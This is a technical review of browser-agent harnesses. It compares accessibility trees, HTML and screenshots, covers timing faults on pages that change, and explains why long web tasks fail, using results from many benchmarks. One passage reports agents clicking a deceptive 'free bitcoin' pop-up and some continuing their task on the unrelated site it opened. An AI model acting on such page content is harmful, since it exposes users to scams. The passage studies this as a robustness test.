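| *average input per step, GPT-5.1 at high effort* | *6,720 tokens* | *56,653 tokens* | *7,446 tokens* |

A score near 50% on 330 tasks has a 95% interval of about ±5 points. GPT-5.1's gain of 17.5 points (58 tasks) and gpt-oss-20b's loss of 18.8 points are therefore too large to plausibly be due to chance. Adding a screenshot to the tree raised the scores of GPT-5.1, Claude and Gemini by only 1.2 to 6.7 points, so its benefit is less certain.

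The effort and thinking settings control how much a model reasons before it acts, and HTML helped more when models reasoned more. GPT-5.1 gained 8.8 points from HTML at low effort and 17.5 at high effort. Gemini's gain rose from 6.0 to 11.2 points with the larger thinking budget.

How well a model does these tasks with the tree is a poor guide to whether HTML will help it. Enomoto and colleagues treat the proprietary models as more capable than the open ones, but gpt-oss-20b and Gemini with the larger budget did about equally well with the tree and ended up 29 points apart with HTML. The ability to use very long inputs probably matters more than performance with the tree, which would also explain why o3-mini, a proprietary model, did worse with HTML.

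Part of the gain from HTML came from its format. The models received the tree as indented lines but the HTML with its tags. When Enomoto and colleagues wrote the tree with tags, GPT-5.1 scored 60.0% with the tree, which reduced HTML's advantage from 17.5 to 13.3 points. When they wrote the HTML as indented lines, Gemini's score with HTML fell from 56.7% to 48.2%. At that score, Gemini completed only nine more tasks than it did with the tree in the same format, a difference that could easily be chance.

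HTML also costs more than the tree. At $1.25 per million input tokens, the price Vardanyan gives for GPT-5.1, ten steps cost about 8 cents with the tree and 71 cents with HTML, not counting the model's output.

### Results by kind of task

Enomoto and colleagues also break the change down by kind of task. Here it is converted into numbers of tasks gained or lost with HTML:

| Kind of task | Tasks | GPT-5.1, high effort | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | gpt-oss-20b, high effort |
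|---|---|---|---|---|
| filtering a list | 60 | +29 | +39 | +3 |
| sorting a list | 60 | +22 | 0 | −7 |
| reading a chart | 40 | +10 | +5 | +1 |
| filling in a form | 50 | −6 | +4 | −18 |
| ordering from a catalogue | 90 | +2 | 0 | −37 |
| searching a knowledge base | 10 | +1 | 0 | −4 |
| using a menu | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

HTML helped the strong models mainly with filtering and sorting, which GPT-4.1 rarely managed with the tree in tests by Kerboua and colleagues. HTML presumably contains information about those controls that the tree omits. The weak model did worse mainly on catalogue orders and forms, where the tree already had the information it needed and the extra text interfered.

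The published breakdown is wrong for two of the Qwen models. For one of them, it attributes a loss of 33.6 points to catalogue orders, which make up only 27.3% of the benchmark. For the three models above, the changes add up to the right totals.

### Blocked clicks and invented IDs

To find out why the scores changed, Enomoto and colleagues counted grounding errors, which here means actions that Playwright rejected. They compared GPT-5.1 and Gemini, each at both settings, with gpt-oss-20b. With HTML, GPT-5.1 and Gemini made fewer of these errors and gpt-oss-20b made more.

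The increase came largely from IDs that didn't exist on the page. With HTML, gpt-oss-20b and Gemini with the small thinking budget gave far more of these than with the tree. GPT-5.1 gave hardly any more, and the larger budget also kept Gemini's number down.

Intercepted clicks, where something covers the target, became less common for every model, especially the stronger ones. Enomoto and colleagues suspect that the models were using `z-index`, a style property that determines which of two overlapping elements is in front. When the list of suggested towns covers the lamp shop's "Continue" button, the tree doesn't show this. In the HTML, the list might have a `z-index` of 1000, which strongly suggests that it floats above the form. A model could then choose a town before trying the button.

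This explanation is plausible but untested, because Enomoto and colleagues didn't remove the layout information from the HTML and run the tasks again. The gpt-oss-20b result may also have a simpler cause. A click on an invented ID fails before anything can intercept it, so the more often the agent invents IDs, the fewer of its clicks can be intercepted. An intercepted click also usually wastes a step without making the whole task fail, so avoiding such clicks may account for only a small part of GPT-5.1's 58 extra tasks.

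Enomoto and colleagues' follow-up in May 2026 gives some indirect evidence. For the 59 WorkArena failures they had traced to the smallest missing piece of HTML, they counted how many depended on each type of information. Text mattered in 30.5% of them, the `value` attribute in 22.0%, `id` in 16.9% and `class` in 10.2%. Style information wasn't among the top five attributes, so it mattered in two cases at most.

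Developers often choose an `id` or `class` that describes what an element is for, such as `filter-toggle` for an unlabelled button. The tree contains neither attribute, so such names could explain much of the gain on filtering tasks. The evidence against layout is weaker than it looks, because the search for critical pieces started from what the models reported using, and a model might not mention a stacking order that only led it to avoid a click.

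All the WorkArena tasks run on ServiceNow's platform, and the useful attributes may differ on other sites. In WebLinx, which tests a model's next action in recorded browsing sessions, text mattered most often, in 59.5% of the 42 cases, followed by link addresses at 16.7%, and `id` wasn't in the top five. HTML would probably help less on a site with randomly generated class names.

### Why shorter observations can also help

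These results are compatible with the studies in which agents did as well or better with less text, partly because the models differ. On WorkArena, Kerboua and colleagues' filter helped Qwen3-235B but not GPT-4.1, and the related Qwen3-VL-235B lost 5 points when Enomoto and colleagues gave it HTML. Both results suggest that these Qwen models work better with short inputs.

A filter removes elements that the task doesn't need, while HTML adds detail about every element, so an agent might do best with detailed HTML for a few relevant elements. Enomoto and colleagues tried this using a program, tuned for WorkArena, that shortened the HTML to about a fifth of its length. The time per step fell by more than half, to 30.2 seconds, but the agent's success rate fell to 84% of its original value.

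A filter's effect also depends on which text it removes. In Kerboua and colleagues' tests, a keyword search that removed 56% of the tree lowered GPT-4.1's success rate on WorkArena by about 8 points, while their GPT-5 mini filter removed slightly more with almost no loss. They accept that strong models can benefit from full HTML, and recommend filtering when the model is weak or when cost or security is a concern.

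### Clicking on a screenshot

A screenshot agent receives a picture of the browser window and answers with a position. *MolmoWeb* describes one such agent, built by Gupta, Wolters and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI. The agent's coordinates run from 0 to 100 in each direction, so in a window of 1280 by 720 pixels, `mouse_click(48.5, 50.2)` becomes a click at about (621, 361). The harness needs neither the DOM nor the accessibility tree, so missing labels and fake buttons matter much less.

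Gupta and colleagues chose screenshots partly because trees can be very long. Enomoto and colleagues found that adding a screenshot to the tree increased GPT-5.1's average input by only 726 tokens, which supports this reasoning. But a screenshot covers only the viewport, so an agent may need ten of them to read a page that the tree covers at once.

Precise pointing is hard for many models, so some harnesses draw numbers on the picture. The technique is called Set-of-Mark prompting. In the version that *VisualWebArena* (2024) describes, it works like this:

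1. A script in the page finds the elements that a user can operate and measures their rectangles.
2. The script draws a box around each element and adds a number.
3. The harness sends the model the marked picture and a text list of the numbered elements.
4. The model answers with a number, and the harness clicks the matching element.

*Beyond Pixels* (2025) says the boxes make up for models' lack of pixel precision. But the boxes share some of the tree's weaknesses, because the script has to recognise an element before it can number it. A clickable `<div>` with no role may not get a number, and a shape painted on a canvas will not get one.

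Marks also work badly on crowded controls. Vardanyan gives the example of a calendar whose days are 24 pixels wide. If every day has a number, the labels overlap and hide the dates, but without numbers, vision models often click the wrong day. He also tried laying a grid over the page so the model could answer "click 4x7", but abandoned it because a grid fine enough for small buttons covered the page.

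*OpenWebVoyager* (2024) left out the marks because open models misread the numbers. It gave its agent an unmarked screenshot and the tree, which supplied the element IDs. The prompt in *Evaluating Long-Context Reasoning in LLM-Based WebAgents* (2025) keeps the marks but numbers them with the tree's element IDs, so the model can find a box in the screenshot and look up the element's name in the tree.

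### WebVoyager's early comparison

*WebVoyager* (He, Yao and colleagues, 2024) was an early paper to compare screenshots with the accessibility tree on live websites. Its main agent, which used GPT-4 Turbo with marked screenshots, completed 59.1% of the tasks. A version that received only the accessibility tree completed 40.1%.

About a third of the difference came from two travel sites. On Booking.com, the text-only agent completed 2.3% of the tasks, compared with 43.2% for the agent that used screenshots. On Google Flights, the figures were 7.1% and 59.5%. He et al. attribute these gaps to the sites' calendars and other complicated controls, which produce long and confusing trees. On the recipe site Allrecipes, which is mostly text, the text-only agent did slightly better, completing 55.6% of the tasks compared with 53.3%.

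The screenshot agent also received each element's type, text and sometimes its `aria-label`, so He and colleagues compared a tree with a picture plus some of the same text. The gap was 19 points when people scored the attempts and about 13 when GPT-4V did. The experiment is now mainly of historical interest, because both models are several generations old.

### MolmoWeb

MolmoWeb has versions with 4 and 8 billion parameters, small enough to run on modest hardware. Most of its training examples came from Gemini 3 Flash, which did tasks by reading the accessibility tree and never used screenshots. The harness took a screenshot at every step and converted each element ID that Gemini chose into a screen position. MolmoWeb then learned to choose the same positions from the screenshots.

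Training on these examples worked better than training on recordings of people. Gupta and colleagues trained one model on 2,700 of the tree agent's trajectories and another on 2,700 human trajectories for the same tasks. The first scored 53.0% on WebVoyager and the second 35.4%. The researchers suggest people explore more on unfamiliar sites, while the tree lets an agent take a more direct route.

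The April 2026 version, *MolmoWeb* (2026), compares the finished agent with larger models on live websites. DeepShop is a set of shopping tasks.

| Model | What it receives | Step limit | WebVoyager | Online-Mind2Web | DeepShop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MolmoWeb-8B | screenshot | 100 | 78.2% | 35.3% | 42.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | tree | 100 | 85.6% | 44.8% | 55.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | tree | 30 | 74.4% | 34.8% | 45.1% |
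| GPT-5 | tree | 30 | 70.6% | 41.9% | 40.7% |
| GPT-5 | tree and marked screenshot | 100 | 90.6% | 57.7% | 49.1% |
| GPT-4o | tree and marked screenshot | 100 | 65.1% | 34.6% | 16.0% |

With the same step limit, MolmoWeb is 7 to 13 points behind the agent it learned from. Gupta and colleagues note that Gemini is presumably a much larger model. MolmoWeb also has to click the right pixels and read text from an image, whereas the tree agent receives the text directly and answers with an ID. The comparison doesn't show how much each of these differences contributes to the gap.

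GPT-5's 20-point advantage with marked screenshots on WebVoyager is also misleading because that agent had 100 steps and the tree agent had 30. Going from 30 to 100 steps raised Gemini's score by 11 points with no change in its input. The marked-screenshot scores also come from a separate study.

MolmoWeb sometimes misreads small print, and it can keep clicking or scrolling in the same place even when nothing changes. It still beats GPT-4o on all three benchmarks, although GPT-4o had both the tree and the marks.

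### A hybrid agent

The agent in Vardanyan's *Building Browser Agents* uses the tree by default. After each action, the harness sends the model a new tree, and the model can request a screenshot if the tree lacks something, such as a chart or an unlabelled calendar. The model can also pass the screenshot to a separate vision model, which finds the clickable areas and returns lines such as `ref=5 "14 November"`. The main model then clicks by reference as usual.

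The tree also has a safety benefit. Before a click, the harness can check the element's name and require the user's approval if the name contains a word such as "delete" or "refund". A harness that receives only the click's coordinates has no name to check.

Vardanyan's agent completed 45 of the 53 challenges (about 85%) in WebGames, a set of small browser tests. People complete 95.7%, and the best agent the benchmark's developers had tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro with Browser Use, completed about 50%. Of the eight failures, five needed fine visual judgement, such as matching colours or copying a pattern of pixels. Two were arcade games too fast for an agent that takes several seconds per action, and one required careful control of cursor speed.

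The result shows that the design can work, but not how much the screenshots contributed. Vardanyan, who founded the company that makes the agent, didn't report results for a version without them. The agent could also perform several actions in one step and had a larger set of commands than many other agents.

### Time and number of steps

In *OSWorld-Human*, Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang (2026) measured how long agents take on desktop tasks. They ran Agent S2 with GPT-4.1 on one task from each of nine applications, first with screenshots alone and then with the accessibility tree added. Generating the tree took between 3 and 26 seconds, depending on how many elements the application had. The tree also made every later prompt longer. These times are for whole desktop applications, so they don't show how long Chrome takes to produce the tree of a web page.

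| Task in | Screenshot | Screenshot and tree | Screenshot, tree and marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 11 steps | 8 steps | 17 steps |
| GIMP, an image editor | 49 steps | 17 steps | 12 steps |
| LibreOffice Calc, a spreadsheet | 14 steps | 50 steps | 10 steps |
| all nine applications | 161 steps | 216 steps | 136 steps |

After Abhyankar and colleagues added the tree, the agent reached its 50-step limit on three tasks, all in LibreOffice, whose trees can have thousands of nodes. In Chrome, adding the tree reduced the number of steps by three, and then adding the marks increased it by nine. Each application had only one task, so differences of this size could easily be chance.

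The study has better evidence on what happens when an agent points at the wrong place. A second agent, GTA1, used only screenshots. One model decided what to click, and another found the coordinates. In 23% of GTA1's failures, the first model chose correctly but the second kept returning the wrong position. When the task was to make Bing the default search engine, the agent spent 72 of its 100 steps in such loops. One loop took 27 minutes and cost $8.47. An agent with the correct element ID would avoid this kind of failure, provided the control was in the tree.

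Abhyankar and colleagues also report that leading agents take 2.7 to 4.3 times more steps than necessary. They get this range by dividing the best agent's success rate, 41.4%, by two efficiency scores, 15.6% and 9.6%. Those scores also fall when an agent wastes steps on tasks it fails, so the range doesn't directly measure extra steps.

### What each representation keeps and loses

*Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) distinguishes between agents that read screenshots, the DOM and the accessibility tree. The table below compares these representations and some combinations of them. The token counts are Enomoto and colleagues' averages for GPT-5.1 on WorkArena. The screenshot count is the number of extra tokens used when a screenshot was added to the tree.

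| What the model receives | What it preserves | Input per step | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| accessibility tree | roles, names, states, element IDs, off-screen elements | 6,720 tokens | colour, stacking order, pictures, canvas content, controls with poor markup |
| HTML | text, link addresses, `id` and `class` names, styles if the harness adds them | 56,653 tokens | how the page finally looks, pictures, canvas content |
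| screenshot | colour, position, pictures, canvas content, which dialog is in front | about 700 tokens | everything off-screen, link addresses, exact click targets |
| screenshot with numbered marks | the same, plus an ID for each element the script recognises | a screenshot and a list of elements | off-screen elements, unrecognised controls, details hidden under the marks |
| tree and screenshot | the tree's names and IDs, plus the appearance of the visible part | 7,446 tokens | the appearance of off-screen parts, IDs for canvas content |

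## Pages that load late or change between reading and clicking

An accessibility tree, a page's HTML and a screenshot each describe the page at one moment. The harness may capture that description before the page has finished loading, or the page may change while the model is choosing an action. In either case, the action can fail even if the description was accurate when captured.

### Why "loaded" has no clear meaning

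Browsers fire a `load` event at the end of a navigation, when the document and its subresources, such as images and scripts, have finished loading (MDN, *browsingContext.load event*). Many older pages are complete at that point, but a modern shop's page may still be an empty layout with a script that is about to request its products from the server. According to Playwright's documentation, pages can still fetch data and fill in the interface after the event, among other things, so "there is no way to tell that the page is loaded".

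Later changes may not fire the `load` event. In a single-page application, the browser loads one HTML document, and scripts swap its contents as the user moves around. A click on a lamp can replace nearly everything on the screen, sometimes without changing the address. Kwon and Lee found that 2.5% of steps within a page in Mind2Web changed more than 90% of the DOM, which they attribute to single-page applications.

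The agent's actions cause some smaller changes, such as the list of towns that opens under a checkout field. Others happen regardless of what the agent does. Gaur and Lane mention cookie banners on a timer, late server responses, redirects when a session ends, and third-party scripts.

### One step on a clock

Here is one step in the lamp shop, with invented times. The agent has just searched for "desk lamp".

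| Time | What the page does | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 s | | the harness clicks "Search" |
| 0.1 s | shows a spinner and requests the lamps | |
| 0.5 s | | the harness reads the tree and calls the model |
| 0.9 s | adds the lamps | the model is still generating |
| 4.0 s | rebuilds the list to add delivery dates | the model is still generating |
| 5.5 s | opens a newsletter dialog | the model is still generating |
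| 7.0 s | | the harness carries out the model's action |

The long gap between observation and action is realistic. *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (Su, Shao and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 6.51 seconds on OSWorld's desktop tasks and a range of about 4 to 15 seconds on Android phones.

They define two timing errors. An observation is premature if the harness takes it before the page has finished responding to the last action, as it does here at 0.5 seconds. An action is stale if it was valid on the page the model read but is no longer valid when the harness executes it. When an ordinary screenshot agent ran 100 OSWorld tasks, 9.6% of steps had a premature observation and 17.4% had a stale action.

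On the shop's page, the timeline can produce three different failures.

**The target isn't in the tree yet.** At 0.5 seconds the tree has a search box and perhaps the text "Loading". If the spinner is an animation with no accessible name, it may not appear in the tree. The model receives a results page without results and may conclude that the shop sells no desk lamps. The harness returns no error because it read the tree successfully.

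**The ID goes stale.** If the model had read the page at 1 second, its observation would have included the lamps, with "Add to Cart" as element 1582. At 4 seconds the script deletes every card and builds new ones. The new button looks the same but is a different element. BrowserGym would search for the old `bid`, find nothing and return an error, which uses up a step. WebArena's original code would click the middle of the rectangle it had stored. That click works if the new button is in the same place, but it hits something else if the delivery dates have pushed the cards down.

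A script can also keep the element and change its contents, as long lists often do when they reuse rows. This is worse because the ID is still valid and the click succeeds, so the agent can buy a different product from the one it chose.

**A different element may receive the click.** At 7 seconds the newsletter dialog covers the button. *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the Forbes home page, where an advertisement loads late and covers part of the area that the agent meant to click, so the click opens the advertiser's page. Playwright's checks would reject such a click, but they don't apply to clicks by coordinates.

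Key presses can also reach the wrong element. *A11yLTLNav* (Ge, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a dialog that opens with the right roles and labels while keyboard focus stays on the page behind it. The paper is about people who use screen readers, but an agent that read the dialog and pressed Enter could likewise activate something behind it.

### Rules for when to read the page

A harness can avoid many premature observations by waiting, and there are four common rules for how long.

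| Rule | When the harness reads the page | Too early if | Too late if |
|---|---|---|---|
| fixed delay | after, say, 2 seconds | the server is slow | the page was ready at once |
| network quiet | after 500 ms with no open requests | a timer triggers the change | the site contacts its server constantly |
| DOM quiet | after 400 ms with no DOM changes | the page is still waiting for the server | a clock or carousel keeps changing |
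| named element | when a given text appears or disappears | the text was already there | the text never comes |

Waiting too long is a cheaper mistake than it looks. Su and colleagues express the time wasted in a step roughly as:

$$W = \max(0,\; t_{\text{read}} - t_{\text{ready}}) + c\,(p + s)$$

The time lost at each step is the idle time after the page was ready, plus the time wasted if the agent observed the page too early or acted on a stale observation. If a wasted step takes 7 seconds, waiting an extra second at every step saves time overall when it prevents a premature observation in more than one step out of seven. But no single delay suits every site, and builders don't agree on one even for a single benchmark. Su and colleagues found pauses from 0 to 10 seconds in OSWorld's official agent scripts.

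Playwright has an option called `networkidle` that waits for network activity to stop. A post on the testing blog Seemingly Works calls it the least reliable way to build a test, because many web applications never stop sending telemetry or checking for updates. The post adds that Playwright's documentation discourages the option.

Waiting for the DOM to stop changing catches changes that need no new request, but the wait can end too early during a slow load. If a spinner appears and the DOM then stays the same for two seconds while the server works, the harness reads the page before its content arrives. *ProgramDistill* (2026), which turns web applications into programming tasks, waits until there are no open requests and the DOM has been unchanged for 400 milliseconds, with a limit of 10 seconds. It discards any recording in which the page failed to settle. That is sensible when collecting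 data, but an agent halfway through a checkout has to work with the page it has.

Waiting for a named element is the most precise rule when the model knows what to expect. Vardanyan's agent has a `wait_for` command that pauses until specified text appears, such as a success message, or disappears, such as "Loading". But the model has to guess the wording. If it waits for "Arc desk lamp" and the shop shows "No results", the command waits until it times out.

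Su and colleagues replaced these rules with NightWatch, a system that uses a small vision model. The model has 0.8 billion parameters and checks the screen up to ten times a second. For training, they labelled still frames from recordings as settled only if the screen then stayed still for a set time, so that the model could learn to tell a finished page from one that had only paused.

This saved time on OSWorld, where NightWatch took 113.1 seconds per task outside the main model's reasoning, compared with 179.8 for a version that waited for the pixels to stop changing. The effect on success is much less clear. The main agent completed 68.0% of the OSWorld tasks with NightWatch and 66.3% with the ordinary pauses, even though NightWatch cut premature observations from 9.6% to 2.6% of steps. Evidently the agent could recover from most of those errors on OSWorld.

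NightWatch raised success from 39.5% to 44.2% on 49 web tasks with constantly changing pages. The gain may be due to chance, because a reimplementation of the same two-second pause scored 33.3% in separate runs.

### WEBSERV: waiting for the network

*WEBSERV* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is an environment for training and testing browsing agents, and it uses the network-quiet rule. Scripts normally request data through one of two browser functions, `fetch` and `XMLHttpRequest`. WEBSERV wraps both to count unfinished requests, adding one when a request starts and subtracting one when it finishes.

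When an agent filters the lamps by price, the sequence might be:

1. WEBSERV checks that the control is still usable, scrolls to it and clicks.
2. The page requests the matching lamps, and the counter goes to 1.
3. The page requests recommendations, and the counter goes to 2.
4. Both responses arrive, the counter returns to 0, and a 500-millisecond wait begins.
5. If another request starts during the wait, the wait begins again after it finishes.
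6. After 500 milliseconds with no open requests, WEBSERV reads the page and sends the model the new observation.

If activity on the page never settles, WEBSERV returns an explicit error at the time limit, so the model at least has a signal that the page may be incomplete.

This does not guarantee fully rendered content, although Lu and colleagues write that it does. The counter misses data that arrives over a WebSocket, a connection that stays open so the server can send updates at any time. It also misses changes that a timer makes. If a search box waits 600 milliseconds after the last keystroke before requesting suggestions, WEBSERV can read the page before the request begins.

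They tested the environment on 110 tasks from WebArena-Lite, covering the shop, the store's back office and GitLab. The scores for WebArena's original environment come from an earlier paper. Converted into tasks, the results are:

| Model | Original environment | WEBSERV | WEBSERV without clickable marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15 | 32 | 16 |
| o3 | 45 | 48 | not reported |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9 | 14 | not reported |
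| GPT-5 | not reported | 52 | 38 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | not reported | 55 | 45 |

The waiting rule probably explains little of the rise in GPT-4o's score, which more than doubled. WEBSERV also replaces the accessibility tree with its own shortened HTML and marks the elements that a user can click. When Lu and colleagues removed those marks but kept the waiting rule, GPT-4o's score fell to 16 tasks, one more than in the original environment. They didn't test the waiting rule separately.

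The rule may still be useful on busy public sites, where late data is more of a problem than on WebArena's sites, which run on the tester's own machines. Legal limits on automated access kept Lu and colleagues from running large tests on live sites.

### Ten agents on pages that change

Waiting can't prevent a page from changing while the model is generating its next action. A March 2026 study by Jiang and colleagues measures how agents handle these changes. Security researchers use the term "time of check to time of use" for the underlying fault, in which a program checks something and then acts as if it were still true.

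Their benchmark, DynWeb, has nine artificial pages that change on a fixed schedule, and the study adds five cases on real websites. The cases cover three kinds of change:

- **Interface changes:** a pop-up covers a link, a carousel moves on, or a late advertisement takes a product's place.
- **Data changes:** a ticket rises from $500 to $700 after the agent has decided to buy it for at most $600.
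- **Expiry:** a one-time password or CAPTCHA runs out before the agent submits it.

Jiang and colleagues ran ten open-source agents on all 14 cases. The agents failed in 125 of the 140 combinations, or 89%. The researchers chose cases in which the page changes at a bad moment, so 89% isn't an estimate of the failure rate in ordinary browsing.

Agent-E, WebVoyager and Browser Use accounted for all 15 successes, which were all on interface changes. These three agents select an element and act on it directly, so if a pop-up appears, the action still goes to the original link or fails. The other seven agents click coordinates and failed every interface case. One of them, Midscene, reads the page's structure but still clicks by position. WebArena's original harness works in much the same way, so it probably has the same weakness, although Jiang and colleagues didn't test it.

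No agent passed any data or expiry case. An element ID doesn't help when the "Buy" button is the correct one and only the price beside it has changed.

### Checking again before the click

Jiang and colleagues' defence uses two built-in browser tools to record changes to the page while the model is working. `MutationObserver` reports added and removed elements, new text, and changes to attributes such as `disabled`, `href` and `aria-label`. `ResizeObserver` reports visible elements that change size. The harness checks both records just before the action and cancels it and alerts the user if either contains a change. Otherwise, it acts.

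They added this to a sample agent from OpenAI that had failed all 14 cases. When they ran each case ten times, it never failed. A warning in the prompt to be careful about page updates had made no difference.

The check added less than 0.05 seconds per step, compared with 5 to 15 seconds for a model call. The page can still change in the roughly 0.13 seconds between the check and the click, because browsers have no command that does both at once. Jiang and colleagues suggest adding one. The agent would submit a click with a condition, such as the button's identity, and the browser would click only if the condition still held.

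The larger drawback is that the monitor cancels actions unnecessarily. It would stop the agent when a rotating advertisement or a countdown clock changes the DOM, even though neither affects the lamp. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge these interruptions but don't report how often they occur. Stopping a bad click also doesn't fix problems such as an expired password, so the task may remain unfinished.

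NightWatch checks more selectively, using its small model to determine whether the target is still present and uncovered. On the changing web pages, it cancelled an action in about 6% of steps. Without that check, the share of actions whose target had changed rose from 3.6% to 15.9%.

After cancelling an action, the agent can call the model again with the new page, but that takes several more seconds. *One Step, Four Clocks* (2026) tests this on a balloon moving at two speeds. At the slower speed, the original click still hit the balloon, but the click made after restarting the model missed. At the faster speed, 4 pixels per second, both missed. Updating the coordinates of the pending click worked in every trial at both speeds. This method suits a target that has moved, but the model needs to make a new decision if something like a price has changed.

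### Network faults and pop-ups

Sometimes a page fails to load. *WAREX* places a proxy between the agent and the website, and the proxy can delay responses or replace them with errors. The tests used GPT-4o with a different agent on each of three benchmarks: an agent that reads the accessibility tree on WebArena, one that also gets a screenshot on REAL (112 tasks on copies of well-known sites), and WebVoyager's own agent on WebVoyager.

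| Condition | WebArena, 660 tasks | REAL | WebVoyager |
|---|---|---|---|
| no fault | 12.4% | 17.0% | 42.0% |
| network error | 3.7% | 4.5% | 2.0% |
| network error, with advice to refresh | 7.1% | 3.6% | 41.0% |
| server error | 5.3% | 7.1% | 30.0% |
| server error, with advice to refresh | 9.0% | 8.9% | 41.0% |

The WebArena agent usually gave up after a network error, and its average attempt fell from 12.6 steps to 3.2. A person would probably have reloaded the page. Adding an instruction to refresh recovered part of the loss on WebArena and nearly all of it on WebVoyager. The WebVoyager figure for server errors is doubtful because the paper's text gives a much smaller gain than its table. The tests used GPT-4o, an old model, and newer ones may recover better.

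Slow scripts are harder to detect than an error page, because the tree has no line for a button that hasn't loaded. Delays of more than 5 seconds clearly hurt the two agents that use Playwright. WebVoyager's agent, which uses the Selenium automation library, got worse only when delays exceeded 30 seconds. On REAL, GPT-4o reloaded pages 46 times and the text-only GPT-OSS 15 times.

Agents usually coped with ordinary pop-ups that had a close button, but not with a deceptive one that offered free bitcoin behind a large "ACCEPT" button. GPT-4o clicked it in 109 of the 112 REAL tasks, GPT-OSS in 110 and Qwen2.5-VL in 97. Some agents then continued the task on the unrelated site that opened, including one that searched there for a laptop.

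### Dialogs outside the page

JavaScript can also open a browser dialog, such as "Delete this address?" with OK and Cancel. The browser draws it outside the page, so it isn't in the accessibility tree, and it blocks the page until someone answers. Playwright dismisses these dialogs by default, so an agent that clicks "Delete" may find the address still there, with no sign that a confirmation dialog appeared.

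*WebOperator* (Dihan, Hashem and colleagues, 2025) detects JavaScript alerts and adds them to the tree as extra nodes, so the model can read an error message or a confirmation request. Vardanyan's agent has a separate `handle_dialog` command, which accepts or dismisses a dialog and can type an answer into it.

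## Why long tasks fail

A missing label or a late pop-up usually spoils a single step. A long task gives such faults many chances to occur, and the model also has to keep track of what it has done and what remains. The simplest way to estimate the effect is to treat every step as a separate risk. If each of $n$ steps succeeds independently with probability $p$, and the task needs all of them, the chance of success is:

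$$P(\text{success}) = p^n$$

An agent that gets 95% of its steps right would complete 36% of 20-step tasks. At 99% per step, it would complete 61% of 50-step tasks.

### Where the formula breaks down

The formula is too pessimistic about errors that an agent can repair. Opening the wrong link costs one step, and going back costs another. If the agent notices and repairs a share $r$ of its errors, the chance of success becomes:

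$$P(\text{success}) = \big(1-(1-p)(1-r)\big)^n$$

If an agent gets each step right with probability $p = 0.95$ and repairs a failed step with probability $r = 0.8$, each step is effectively 99% reliable. The agent then completes 82% of 20-step tasks instead of 36%, if the step limit leaves room for repairs. Repairs are common in practice. In Dihan and colleagues' tests of WebOperator, about 40% of successful WebArena attempts included at least one return to an earlier page or state.

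Some errors have no repair. If the agent orders the wrong lamp or deletes the wrong review, going back a page doesn't undo it.

Errors also tend to occur together in the same attempt. WebArena's shop rates products out of 100, so 80 means four stars. Suppose the agent has to check 20 lamps for a rating of at least four stars, and the model misreads the scale in 5% of attempts. If it misjudges lamps only in those attempts, the success rate is 95%. If it instead had an independent 5% chance of misjudging each lamp, the success rate would be 36%. But rechecking the lamps doesn't help when the model has misread the scale, because it applies the same wrong scale again.

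One early mistake can make a long attempt fail. *A Subgoal-driven RL Framework for Improving Long-Horizon Web Agents* (Wang, Gooding and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from WebArena. The agent had to find the Pennsylvania college where the television series *The Chair* was filmed, then look it up on the map. At its third step it opened the Wikipedia article on a 2007 film with the same title, and it never recovered. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) argues that this is typical, and that the turning point usually comes within two to four steps. Its short examples illustrate the claim but don't show how often it holds.

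### WebChoreArena: memory and arithmetic

*WebChoreArena* (Miyai, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) contains 532 tedious tasks for four of WebArena's sites, excluding the map. In one task, the agent must add up the comments on a forum's 40 most commented posts. In another, it must find pricing rules on one page and apply them to an order on a different page. The agents read the accessibility tree, plus a screenshot for the few tasks that need one, and had up to 50 steps.

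| Model | Harness | WebArena, without the map | WebChoreArena |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | AgentOccam | 42.8% | 6.8% |
| GPT-4o | BrowserGym | 36.4% | 2.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | AgentOccam | 52.0% | 23.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | BrowserGym | 51.5% | 23.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | AgentOccam | 54.8% | 37.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | BrowserGym | 59.2% | 44.9% |

All three models are now old, but their results are still informative. GPT-4o did moderately well on ordinary browsing but almost completely failed when it had to remember and combine what it read. Gemini's performance dropped much less. Miyai and colleagues tested early task ideas on a Claude-based agent to find its limits, so the benchmark may be slightly harder for Claude than for the other two.

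Agents completed fewer of these tasks when they were given screenshots as well as the tree. On a sample of 102 tasks in BrowserGym, Gemini completed 47 with the tree alone and 40 with both, while Claude completed 25 with the tree alone and 12 with both. One possible reason is that a picture can be less exact than the text. For example, a review that looks like four stars on the screen has a rating of 78 in the tree.

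### Odysseys: long tasks on the live web

*Odysseys* (Jang, Koh and colleagues, 2026) contains 200 tasks that each involve several live websites. Many are based on people's browsing histories. The instructions average 272 words. One hard task is to plan a trip to all 30 Major League Baseball stadiums, with a game, transport, lodging and local food for each.

The agents had up to 100 steps. Each task has about six requirements, which a language model judges separately, and the task counts as complete only if all of them pass. On 120 attempts, this method agreed with people's verdicts 92.6% of the time, compared with 75.2% for a judge that gave one verdict on the whole attempt.

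| Model | Easy (45) | Medium (46) | Hard (109) | All tasks | Requirements met | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.8% | 71.7% | 11.0% | 44.5% | 68.9% | 81.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 80.0% | 58.7% | 3.7% | 33.5% | 55.4% | 64.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.2% | 50.0% | 1.8% | 31.0% | 49.8% | 80.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 31.1% | 17.4% | 4.6% | 13.5% | 42.6% | 78.3 |

These results also contradict the idea that errors are independent. If Opus had met each requirement with an independent 68.9% chance, it would have completed only about 10% of the tasks. It completed more than that, partly because the tasks were a mix of easy and hard. But even on the hard tasks, where it met 53.2% of requirements, it completed 11%, compared with the roughly 2% expected if errors were independent.

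The agents worked from screenshots on a virtual desktop, so missing labels and other defects in the accessibility tree can't explain their failures. A better tree alone wouldn't fix the problems of planning and memory.

### How long attempts go wrong

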